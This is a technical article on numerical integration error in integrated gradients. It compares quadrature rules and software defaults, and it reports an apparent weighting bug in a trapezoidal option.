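# Numerical integration error and the completeness gap in integrated gradients

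## What integrated gradients computes and why it has to be approximated

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. If a classifier labels an image "fireboat", IG gives each pixel a number, called its attribution, that represents the pixel's share of the "fireboat" score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gave the method its standard form, and IG has become a common interpretability tool, partly because it needs only the network's gradients. The definition contains an integral that nobody can evaluate exactly for most networks. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, so reported attributions differ from the exact values by some numerical error. The size of that error depends on the network, the summation rule and the number of points.

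### From gradients to integrated gradients

A function's gradient is the list of its partial derivatives, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when one input feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the partial derivatives are the coefficients, and multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value gives a reasonable account of how much that feature contributed to the output. This stops working in a deep network because of saturation. Once the input contains plenty of evidence for a class, the output flattens out, and the features that determined it can have gradients close to zero.

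In their earlier paper *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan tested the Inception image classifier on a photograph, which it labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.994. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.997, so the classification did not need those pixels despite their large gradients.

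Their remedy was to collect gradients from other places than the input itself. The user picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image or, for a text model, a set of all-zero embeddings (embeddings are the vectors of numbers that represent words inside the model). IG then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each feature's gradient over the journey, and multiplies the average by the amount that the feature changed. In symbols, the attribution of feature $i$ is

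$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the function that the network computes, from $n$ input features to one number; $x$ is the input and $x'$ the baseline; $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are their values for feature $i$; and $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature. The variable $\alpha$ is the path position, which runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The function of $\alpha$ under the integral sign is the integrand. Each feature has its own, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels comes with 150,528 separate integrals, all along the same line. Economists knew the formula long before, as the Aumann–Shapley rule for dividing the cost of a project among its users.

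Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a one-input network that computes $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient at the input is zero, which would suggest that $x$ had no influence. Along the path from the baseline to the input, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this average by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1.

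### Completeness

That attribution equals the change in the output, and the agreement is general. Exact IG attributions always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is completeness, and the proof takes a few lines. Let $\phi(\alpha)$ be the network's output at path position $\alpha$, so that $\phi(0) = F(x')$ and $\phi(1) = F(x)$. By the chain rule, this output changes along the path at the rate

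$$\phi'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\cdot(x_i - x'_i)$$

The left-hand side is the directional derivative. We integrate both sides over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $\phi(1) - \phi(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. The right side becomes a sum of integrals, one per feature. Each integral is that feature's attribution, since the factor $x_i - x'_i$ does not depend on $\alpha$ and can be moved outside the integral.

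The proof needs a condition on $F$ because ReLU networks have kinks where the derivative doesn't exist. The 2017 paper requires $F$ to be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of measure zero, but this is not quite sufficient. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give the counterexample of Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. They correct the proposition by requiring $F$ to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved, and differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. The second requirement is needed because a path can run along a kink. For example, $\max(x, y)$ has its kink on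 the line $x = y$, which contains the entire straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$.

For ordinary networks of linear layers, ReLUs and pooling, this is mostly a technical detail. Jumps in the output are more serious, because the gradients on either side don't reflect them and the attributions cannot add up to the full change. A decision tree's output jumps at every threshold. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes an extension, *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, that attributes each jump to the feature whose threshold the path crosses. Mixture-of-experts language models can also jump, because they send each token to a few of their many subnetworks and the selection can switch abruptly along the path. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) traced large failures of completeness to such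 switches.

### Why the integral has no closed form

The sum of the integrals can be computed to machine precision with two runs of the network, one on the input and one on the baseline, because it equals $F(x) - F(x')$. This works because the integrands add up to the directional derivative, which is the derivative of the network's output along the path. A single feature's integrand is only one term of that sum, and in general it is not the derivative of any function we can readily evaluate, so its integral has to be approximated.

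A network with one nonlinear unit shows where the trouble starts. If $F(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, with weights $w$, bias $b$ and activation function $\sigma$, then every feature's integrand is the same curve multiplied by a different constant, so each feature simply receives a fixed fraction of the total:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{w_i(x_i - x'_i)}{w \cdot (x - x')}\,\bigl(F(x) - F(x')\bigr)$$

as long as the denominator is not zero. A weighted sum of many such units is just as easy, because one can treat them separately and add up the results. A second nonlinear layer spoils this. The integrand for feature $i$ is now a product: the slope of the outer layer, which depends on all the features together, times the slope of the inner layer with respect to feature $i$. The proportions between features shift as $\alpha$ moves, and the known total no longer settles the shares.

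*NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) shows the same limit in a different setting. Its single-stage networks have exact antiderivatives, but the stacked versions need numerical integration because composing nonlinear functions does not generally preserve closed-form integrability. For graph neural networks, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, identify activations and normalization layers as the obstacles to exact integration, and they designed a polynomial network without either. However, most people who want an explanation already have a trained network and must work with its integrand.

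### The 2017 sum and its cost

What Sundararajan and colleagues proposed instead was to add up gradients at $m$ equally spaced points:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Bigr)$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps. The points start one step from the baseline and end at the input. This method is a quadrature rule, which approximates an integral by a weighted sum of the integrand at chosen points. More accurate quadrature rules exist.

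Each point requires one forward pass through the network to compute the output and one backward pass to compute its derivatives with respect to all the features at once. The total computation is therefore about $m$ times that of a single gradient, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes for bank forecasting models, and it does not rise steeply with the number of features. This was one of the arguments for the method. The rival Shapley–Shubik method switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all possible orderings. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, even a single ordering takes 10,000 calls to the network.

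Still, explaining one prediction with 300 steps takes 300 forward and 300 backward passes, while making the prediction takes one forward pass. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which uses IG to help detect adversarial text, going from 10 steps to 100 raised the time per sample from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds. Batching reduces the time because the path is a straight line, so software can compute all the points beforehand and run many of them through the network together. Guided IG, a variant, can't batch its points this way because each one depends on the computation at the previous one. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), it took about 20 times as long per step as plain IG.

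The 2017 paper offers a rule of thumb that 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. It recommends checking whether the attributions approximately add up to the difference between the two outputs, and raising the number of steps, $m$, if they do not. The paper presents this range as practical experience, without a table of errors to support it, and does not specify what the 5% is a percentage of. Since the check compares totals, the natural reading is an error in the total. For a translation network, the paper reports going beyond this range, using 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was "highly nonlinear". Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, explain more specifically that the error can become severe when gradients vary sharply along the path.

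The one-input network from before shows how rough the rule is at its lower end. The exact attribution is 1. With 20 steps the sum is 0.90, which is not within 5% even for this very simple nonlinear function. With 21 steps it is 0.95. The extra step makes such a difference because, with 20 steps, one of the points lands exactly on the kink, where common software sets the gradient of a ReLU to zero. With 300 steps the sum is 0.993.

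Current practice comes from this advice. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) repeats the range of 20 to 300 gradient calls. TensorFlow's official tutorial also gives this range, with a warning that an accurate integral can take thousands of steps. Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, defaults to 50 steps and a different quadrature rule, according to its documentation page *Integrated Gradients*. The library can also return the result of the 2017 check, under the name "convergence delta", but this option is off by default. Nguyen was still using the original sum in 2026.

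### Logit or probability

A classifier has at least two outputs that $F$ could represent. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, called the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. IG satisfies completeness for either output, but the integrands differ, and so do the attributions.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that, leaving aside the influence of the other classes' logits, the gradient of the probability $p$ is the gradient of the logit multiplied by $p(1 - p)$. This factor is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Using the probability as the output therefore gives little weight to the parts of the path where it is close to 0 or 1, and most of the weight to the part in between. If the probability rises sharply over a short stretch,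 the integrand becomes a narrow bump that evenly spaced points can easily sample badly. Using the logit doesn't guarantee an easy integrand either. In the same paper, the target logit of the Inception-v3 classifier had on average made 90% of its total rise by $\alpha = 0.28$.

There is no settled convention for whether $F$ should be a probability or a logit, as *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also observes. The 2017 paper defines $F$ with values between 0 and 1, and TensorFlow's tutorial differentiates the probability. Miglani and colleagues used logits for their main experiments. Feng and colleagues have to use logits, because softmax would destroy the polynomial form that their exact integral depends on.

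The choice of output can change how the features rank. Nguyen ran IG on a mixture-of-experts language model with 120 questions and compared the rankings of the prompt tokens when the target was the logit, the probability or the log probability. The rank correlations were between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of that disagreement may be numerical error, since completeness fails badly on this model, but the three targets also have different gradients, so there is no reason to expect them to give the same ranking. A step count that suits one output may not suit another, so published step counts are hard to compare unless the papers also state which output they used.

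### Measures of error and of heatmap quality

The completeness gap is the sum of the computed attributions minus the actual change in output, $\sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i - (F(x) - F(x'))$. Captum uses the same sign convention. The relative gap is the absolute value of the gap divided by the absolute change in output. In the one-input example with 20 steps, the gap is −0.10 and the relative gap is 10%.

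A feature's attribution error is the difference between its computed attribution and its exact integral. If completeness holds for the exact integrals, the completeness gap is the sum of these errors over all features. The gap therefore equals the attribution error when there is only one feature, but errors of opposite sign can cancel when there are more. Computing the gap takes only two extra forward passes, while computing the attribution errors requires the exact integrals or very good approximations of them.

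Insertion and deletion scores instead measure how well an attribution map explains a prediction. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced them in their usual form. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. A fast drop gives a small area under the curve, which counts as good. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, and a large area counts as good. Both scores use only the pixel order from the attribution map, so a numerical error of any size leaves them unchanged if it preserves that order.

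## Riemann sums, the trapezoidal rule and Gauss-Legendre quadrature

The integration rules in common use for IG all have the same form. They compute the gradient at a set of path positions $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$, multiply each gradient by a weight $w_k$ and add up the results:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^m w_k\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha_k(x - x')\bigr)$$

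The sum from the 2017 paper uses $\alpha_k = k/m$ and $w_k = 1/m$. Computing a gradient takes the same amount of work at every point on the path, so a different choice of $m$ points and weights needs no more computation. Some choices are far more accurate when the integrand is smooth, but they lose much of this advantage when it has jumps, as it does in ReLU networks.

The table gives the five standard rules for an integrand $g$ on the interval from 0 to 1. The error is the computed value minus the exact integral. Each rule has its own $\xi$, which is some position on the path.

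| Rule | Points | Weights | Error | Rate for smooth integrands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | $0, \frac1m, \dots, \frac{m-1}{m}$ | $\frac1m$ each | $-\dfrac{g'(\xi)}{2m}$ | $1/m$ |
| Right | $\frac1m, \frac2m, \dots, 1$ | $\frac1m$ each | $+\dfrac{g'(\xi)}{2m}$ | $1/m$ |
| Midpoint | $\frac{1}{2m}, \frac{3}{2m}, \dots, \frac{2m-1}{2m}$ | $\frac1m$ each | $-\dfrac{g''(\xi)}{24m^2}$ | $1/m^2$ |
| Trapezoidal, $m$ intervals | $0, \frac1m, \dots, 1$ ($m+1$ points) | $\frac1m$, but $\frac{1}{2m}$ at both ends | $+\dfrac{g''(\xi)}{12m^2}$ | $1/m^2$ |
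| Gauss-Legendre, $n$ points | $\frac{1+t_j}{2}$, where $t_j$ are the zeros of the Legendre polynomial $P_n$ | $\dfrac{1}{(1-t_j^2)\,P_n'(t_j)^2}$ | $-\dfrac{(n!)^4\,g^{(2n)}(\xi)}{(2n+1)\,((2n)!)^3}$ | geometric if $g$ is analytic |

Every feature shares the same points and weights, so the attributions sum to the rule's estimate of the integral of the directional derivative. Feng and colleagues use this to prove that the absolute completeness gap of a right Riemann sum equals its error in integrating that one function.

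### Evenly spaced points

Left, right and midpoint Riemann sums divide the path into $m$ intervals of length $1/m$ and treat the integrand as constant within each. A left sum uses the value at the start of each interval. If the integrand rises with slope $g'$, the sum misses a triangle of width $1/m$ and height $g'/m$ in each interval, with area $g'/(2m^2)$. These areas add up to the error in the table. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) bounds the left sum's error in the same way, by half the sum of $|g'|h^2$ over intervals of length $h$. The intervals in that bound can have different lengths, so it is a starting point for spacing the steps unevenly.

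The average slope of $g$ along the path is $g(1) - g(0)$, so the error of a right sum is approximately $(g(1) - g(0))/(2m)$, which depends only on the gradients at the baseline and the input. If a feature has a positive attribution and its gradient has saturated by the time the path reaches the input, $g(1)$ is smaller than $g(0)$, so a right sum underestimates the attribution and a left sum overestimates it by about the same amount.

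The midpoint rule removes this error without any extra gradients. A sloping integrand lies above the midpoint value on one side of the interval and below it on the other, so these differences cancel, leaving only the error from curvature. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison for attribution along learned paths in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*. They note that a left sum and a midpoint sum need the same number of gradients, but for smooth scores the midpoint error falls with the square of that number.

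The trapezoidal rule connects neighbouring values with straight lines and measures the area underneath. For the same number of intervals, its error is about twice the midpoint rule's and has the opposite sign, because on a curve that bends upwards the connecting lines run above the curve. The rule is also closely related to the right sum:

$$T = R - \frac{g(1) - g(0)}{2m}$$

where $T$ is the trapezoidal and $R$ the right sum with the same intervals. Anyone who has already computed a right sum can therefore turn it into a trapezoidal one with a single extra gradient, taken at the baseline.

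Simpson's rule fits parabolas to the integrand. It gives $(2M + T)/3$, where $M$ is the midpoint sum and $T$ is the trapezoidal sum. Their curvature errors cancel, and the remaining error falls as the fourth power of the number of intervals. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) compares the right Riemann sum, the trapezoidal rule and Simpson's rule, which differ only in their weights, on a regression model of wine data whose exact IG attributions are known. With the right Riemann sum, the attributions for all features converged at a similar rate, with no obvious connection to their size.

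### A smooth example

Take $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$, with the baseline at $(0, 0)$ and the input at $(1, 1)$. At path position $\alpha$ both coordinates equal $\alpha$. The partial derivatives are $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$, so the two integrands are $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$, and the exact attributions are

$$\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac23, \qquad \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac13$$

They sum to 1, which is the change in the output. With ten intervals, the rules give the following.

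| Rule | Gradients | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 0.770 | 0.385 | 1.155 |
| Left | 10 | 0.570 | 0.285 | 0.855 |
| Trapezoidal | 11 | 0.670 | 0.335 | 1.005 |
| Midpoint | 10 | 0.665 | 0.3325 | 0.9975 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 2 | 0.6667 | 0.3333 | 1 |

With ten gradients each, the right sum has a relative gap of 15.5% and the midpoint rule has a gap of 0.25%. The right sum would need about 600 steps to match the midpoint rule. The numbers also agree with the error formulas. The directional derivative is $3\alpha^2$, whose second derivative is 6, so the trapezoidal error should be $6/1200 = 0.005$ and the midpoint error $-6/2400 = -0.0025$.

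In this example even the right Riemann sum correctly attributes exactly twice as much to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. The two integrands are multiples of each other, so every rule has the same percentage error on both. In a deep network the integrands have different shapes, so the errors can also change the proportions between features.

### Why Gauss-Legendre needs so few points

Gauss-Legendre quadrature is accurate because it chooses the points as well as the weights. Virginia Tech's *Lecture 24* suggests that a two-point rule might integrate every cubic polynomial exactly, since the rule has four adjustable numbers and a cubic has four coefficients. Such a rule exists. By symmetry, its points on the interval from 0 to 1 should be $\frac12 - d$ and $\frac12 + d$, each with a weight of one half. The rule then gives $\frac14 + d^2$ for the integral of $\alpha^2$, which should be $\frac13$, so $d =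 1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.289$ and the points are about 0.211 and 0.789. The symmetry makes the rule exact for $\alpha^3$ as well. The integrands in the example are quadratic, so two gradients are enough for the exact answer.

Gauss-Legendre quadrature with $n$ points is exact for every polynomial up to degree $2n - 1$. The proof, which lecture notes from the University of Oxford give for a more general family of rules, relies on the Legendre polynomials. If $P_n$ is the Legendre polynomial of degree $n$, the integral from −1 to 1 of $P_n$ times any polynomial of lower degree is zero. The rule's points are the $n$ zeros of $P_n$, which all lie inside this interval.

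Let $p$ be any polynomial of degree at most $2n - 1$. Dividing it by $P_n$ gives

$$p(t) = q(t)\,P_n(t) + r(t)$$

where the quotient $q$ and the remainder $r$ both have degree at most $n - 1$. The product $qP_n$ integrates to zero, because $q$ has a lower degree than $P_n$. It also adds nothing to the weighted sum, because $P_n$ is zero at every one of the points. Both the integral and the sum therefore depend only on $r$. Having $n$ weights is enough to get the integrals of $1, t, \dots, t^{n-1}$ right, and the rule uses exactly the weights that do so. It therefore integrates $r$ exactly, and with it $p$.

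No rule with $n$ points is exact for every polynomial of degree $2n$. For any points $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_n$, the polynomial $(\alpha - \alpha_1)^2 \cdots (\alpha - \alpha_n)^2$ has degree $2n$ and is zero at all of them, so the rule gives zero with any weights, while the true integral is positive. According to John D. Cook's *Legendre polynomials*, the error of Gauss-Legendre quadrature is the integral of this polynomial, with the Gauss points as the $\alpha_i$, times the $2n$-th derivative of the integrand at some point, divided by $(2n)!$.

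The factor in front of the derivative in the error formula shrinks very fast as points are added, from 1/4320 for two points to about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ for five. For this reason, *Faster Training of Neural ODEs Using Gauß-Legendre Quadrature* (2023) uses the rule instead of evenly spaced ones to train networks defined by differential equations. However, the high derivatives of many functions grow nearly as fast as the factor shrinks, so a factor near $10^{-13}$ doesn't imply an error that small.

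The function $F(x) = \log(1 + x)$ is a more realistic example because it isn't a polynomial. Its exact attribution from 0 to 1 is 0.6931. With three gradients, the right sum gives 0.6167, the midpoint rule gives 0.6898 and Gauss-Legendre gives 0.69312. Each further Gauss point reduces the error by a factor of about 34, which is what "geometric" means in the table. The midpoint rule would need almost six times as many points for the same improvement.

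### Narrow bumps

These rates apply once the points are close enough together to follow the integrand. A probability output can produce narrow bumps in the integrand, which may take many points to follow. An example is $F(x) = \sigma(50(x - \frac12))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1. The output rises from practically 0 to practically 1, so the exact attribution is 1, and the gradient is a bump that takes up about 7% of the path.

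Gauss-Legendre is less accurate than the midpoint rule for this function, even though the function has derivatives of every order. With ten points, the midpoint rule gives 0.71 and Gauss-Legendre gives 0.34. With twenty, they give 0.99 and 0.88.

This happens because Gauss points crowd together towards the ends of the path, and in the middle they are about 57% further apart than the same number of evenly spaced points. They are closer together only in the outermost 11% or so at each end. Gauss-Legendre therefore covers a bump very near the baseline better than the midpoint rule does, but covers one in the middle less well. It converges quickly again once there are enough points to resolve the bump, but 20 steps may not be enough.

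### A measurement of the midpoint rate

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how the error of the midpoint rule falls in practice. It applies IG to functions that take data on the users of a social network and return one number for the whole group's activity. Each user's attribution is that user's share of the number. One such function is the logarithm of 1 plus the product of three population averages (reach, posting activity and replies received). Its integral has an exact formula, so the researchers could compute the true error.

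On data from 10,000 Bluesky users, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a relative error of $4.0 \times 10^{-3}$ with 5 points, $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ with 10, $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ with 30 and $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ with 300. Using 60 times as many points, from 5 to 300, reduces the error by a factor of about 3,600, or $60^2$. This matches the textbook rate of $1/K^2$, where $K$ is the number of points. For functions without an exact formula, the paper uses 30 points by default. It justifies this choice by noting that results varied by about $3 \times 10^{-2}$ between small samples of users, which is more than a hundred times the integration error.

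In further tests on synthetic data, still with 30 midpoints, the result for a quadratic function was correct to machine precision, because its integrand is a straight line and the midpoint rule integrates straight lines exactly. For a function built on softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the average absolute error was $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$.

All of these functions are smooth, as the paper's theory requires. The theory assumes continuous second derivatives and requires a smooth substitute for any maximum in an indicator. The results are good evidence that the $1/m^2$ rate holds under these conditions, even with thousands of features, but they provide little evidence about image classifiers with ReLUs.

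### Random sampling

Another way to estimate an average is to draw the path positions at random. The estimate is then correct on average. Its typical error is the standard deviation of the integrand along the path divided by $\sqrt{m}$, so halving the error takes four times as many gradients.

For $x_1^2x_2$, the directional derivative $3\alpha^2$ has a standard deviation of 0.89, so ten random points give a typical error of 0.28 in the sum of the attributions. This is larger than the error of any rule above, including the left and right sums. Random sampling would need about 128,000 gradients to match the error of 0.0025 that the midpoint rule reaches with ten.

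Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, found a similar contrast for a variant of IG that averages over many baselines drawn at random from the straight path. Running IG separately for each baseline gives an error that falls as $m^{-1/2}$. They proved that the average equals a single integral along the original path, in which each gradient is weighted by the probability that the random baseline comes before it. A right sum computes this integral with an error that falls as $m^{-1}$ if the integrand is continuously differentiable. In their test on a logistic function of three variables, the right sum was more accurate by orders of magnitude for the same number of gradients. Moving the points to the middle of the intervals would presumably have improved the rate to $m^{-2}$. The variant is not a substitute for IG, because its attributions do not sum to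 the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline.

Random sampling is easier to justify when averaging over a data set of baselines as well as the path, since no evenly spaced grid can cover thousands of dimensions. It also puts very few conditions on the integrand, and its error falls as $m^{-1/2}$ with or without jumps. But for a single path and a single baseline, deterministic rules still converge faster, because their error falls roughly as $1/m$ even with jumps.

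### Jumps from ReLU units

A ReLU network's output is continuous, but its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off along the path. The error formulas in the table contain derivatives of the integrand, which do not exist at these jumps, so the formulas do not apply.

The one-input network from before, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, shows the effect. With the baseline at 0 and the input moved from 2 to 3, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 at $\alpha = \frac13$, and the exact attribution is still 1. Any rule computes 3 times the total weight of the points that lie before the jump. For Gauss-Legendre this gives:

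| Gauss points | Points before the jump | Their total weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.500 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.113 | 0.278 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.069 and 0.330 | 0.500 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.047 and 0.231 | 0.358 | 1.07 |

Gauss-Legendre quadrature does worse with four points than with three. The second of the four points lies at 0.330, just before the jump at 0.333, so its full weight of 0.326 counts even though much of the interval it represents lies after the jump. The same thing can happen with many more points. The attribution is 0.99 with 49 Gauss points and 1.04 with 50, because one more point falls before the jump. The midpoint rule gives 1.02 with 50 points and happens to be exactly right with three.

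A single successful test can therefore also mislead. With the input at 2 instead of 3, the jump is at $\alpha = \frac12$. Gauss points are symmetric about the middle, so any even number of them puts exactly half the weight on each side, and the result is exact. The first example in Captum's documentation is a small ReLU network whose jump is also exactly halfway. Its computed attributions are 1.5 and −0.5, with a completeness gap of about 0.00001. A later example on the same page has its jump at $\alpha = \frac13$. With 100 Gauss points, the attributions are 3.3428 and −1.3371 instead of the exact 10/3 and −4/3, and the gap is 0.0057. For a polynomial of moderate degree, 100 Gauss points would be exact up to rounding. In this example, the midpoint rule would have a gap of 0.01 with 100 points and none with 99.

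No rule that fixes its points in advance can avoid this. A rule's $m$ points divide the path into at most $m + 1$ stretches, so at least one stretch has a length of $1/(m+1)$ or more. Take two integrands that are identical except that one drops by $J$ just after the start of this stretch and the other drops by $J$ just before its end. They have the same values at all the points, so the rule gives the same answer for both. Their exact integrals differ by at least $J/(m+1)$, less an amount that can be made as small as we like, so the answer must be wrong by about $J/(2(m+1))$ or more for at least one of them. This is true for any choice of weights, because the values at the points don't depend on where in the stretch the jump is.

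The midpoint rule has a matching upper limit on its error of $V/(2m)$, where $V$ is the total variation of the integrand (the sum of its rises and falls along the path, including jumps). So for a single jump, the midpoint rule's worst-case error is about as small as a fixed rule allows. Gauss-Legendre is somewhat worse for jumps in the middle of the path, where its points are further apart, and somewhat better for jumps near the ends.

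Some integrands have no jumps but are not perfectly smooth. Xiang and Bornemann (2012), in *On the convergence rates of Gauss and Clenshaw-Curtis quadrature*, classify integrands by how quickly their coefficients shrink when they are written as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials. If the coefficients fall as $n^{-s-1}$ for some $s > 0$, so does the error of Gauss quadrature, although for $s$ below 2 they have numerical evidence rather than a proof. An integrand with a kink but no jump, such as a network with squared ReLUs would produce, has $s = 1$, so its error falls as $1/n^2$, no faster than with the midpoint rule. A jump corresponds to the limiting case $s = 0$ and a rate of $1/n$.

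Real networks have many units, and the path may cross thousands of kinks. If each jump is small and the resulting errors differ in sign, much of the error can cancel, and at the scale of 50 steps the integrand may look fairly smooth. Gauss-Legendre can therefore do well on a ReLU network at moderate step counts, even though its rate must eventually fall back to $1/m$. The theory doesn't determine which rule needs fewer steps on a given network, so this has to be measured against exact integrals. Captum's documentation describes Gauss-Legendre as the rule that "approximates the fastest", which is true for smooth integrands with enough points but, as the examples above show, not in general.

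### What the libraries do by default

Software packages agree on the number 50 but not on the rule, or on what the number counts.

Captum's source code uses Gauss-Legendre quadrature with 50 points by default and also offers left, right, midpoint and trapezoidal sums. Seldon's explanation library, Alibi, has the same default and options, according to *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients*. Xplique, a library for TensorFlow models, uses the trapezoidal rule because, according to its documentation, it is more accurate than a left sum. *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* (Nain, 2020), an example on the Keras website, and TensorFlow's tutorial also use the trapezoidal rule.

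| Software | Default rule | Default setting | Gradients computed | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Gauss-Legendre | 50 points | 50 | on request |
| Alibi | Gauss-Legendre | 50 points | 50 | always returned |
| Xplique | trapezoidal | 50 points | 50 | not returned |
| Keras example | trapezoidal | 50 intervals | 51 | not returned |
| TensorFlow tutorial | trapezoidal | 50 intervals | 51 | not returned |

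"IG with 50 steps" in a paper's methods section does not identify the integration rule, which can matter a good deal, unlike the difference between 50 and 51 gradients. TensorFlow's tutorial gives the right Riemann sum from the 2017 paper as its written formula, but its code computes a trapezoidal sum. Its examples also depart from its default number of intervals, using 240 for the fireboat and 55 for a panda.

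The trapezoidal option in Alibi has a more consequential problem. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods* places $n$ points at equal distances from 0 to 1, ends included. That makes $n - 1$ intervals, so the inner points should have a weight of $1/(n-1)$ and the two end points half of that. The code instead uses $1/n$ for the inner points and $1/(2n)$ for the ends. The weights then add up to

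$$(n-2)\cdot\frac1n + 2\cdot\frac{1}{2n} = \frac{n-1}{n}$$

when they should add up to 1. Every attribution comes out too small by a fraction of $1/n$, on top of the ordinary error of the rule.

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere on the path, so a single gradient at any point is enough for exact attributions. With this trapezoidal option and $n$ points, however, the attributions fall short of the change in output by a fraction $1/n$, which is 2% for 50 points and 50% for two. For $x_1^2x_2$ with ten points, a correct trapezoidal rule gives a sum of 1.006, and this option gives 0.906. The error from this mistake shrinks only as $1/n$, so the option loses the $1/n^2$ convergence that is the reason for choosing a trapezoidal rule.

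The same weights are very probably in Captum. A comment at the top of Alibi's module says it is a copy of Captum's, and tdhook, a PyTorch library that independently adapted the same Captum file, has identical weights. Captum's attribution code multiplies the gradients by the weights it receives and sums the results without rescaling, so nothing later would correct the total. In both copies, the comment describing the weights says only that their sum is "smaller than or equal to one".

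The damage is limited because the weights of the other four rules, including the default Gauss-Legendre, add up to 1. The trapezoidal option also shrinks all attributions by the same factor, so the order of the features and the look of a heatmap don't change. However, the error makes the trapezoidal rule seem much less accurate than it is when compared with the other rules. It can also mislead a user who watches the completeness gap, because part of the gap has nothing to do with the model. Multiplying the attributions by $n/(n-1)$ fixes the problem. The Keras and TensorFlow code avoids it by averaging each pair of neighbouring gradients and then taking the mean over the intervals, which makes the weights add up to 1.

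## Networks whose integral can be computed exactly

For some networks, IG needs no approximation. In a ReLU network, the integrands are constant between jumps, so an algorithm that finds the jumps can add up the exact integral. Some researchers have instead changed the network so that one or eight gradients give the exact answer. Exact attributions also let researchers measure the attribution error of the ordinary integration rules on real image classifiers.

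### Why the gradient is constant between kinks

A ReLU unit in effect multiplies its input by 1 or by 0. A network with two hidden layers therefore computes

$$F(x) = W_3 D_2\bigl(W_2 D_1(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\bigr) + b_3$$

where the $W$s are weight matrices and the $b$s are biases. $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. They depend on $x$, but they change only when some unit switches. Until then the gradient is the product $W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$, which does not contain $x$.

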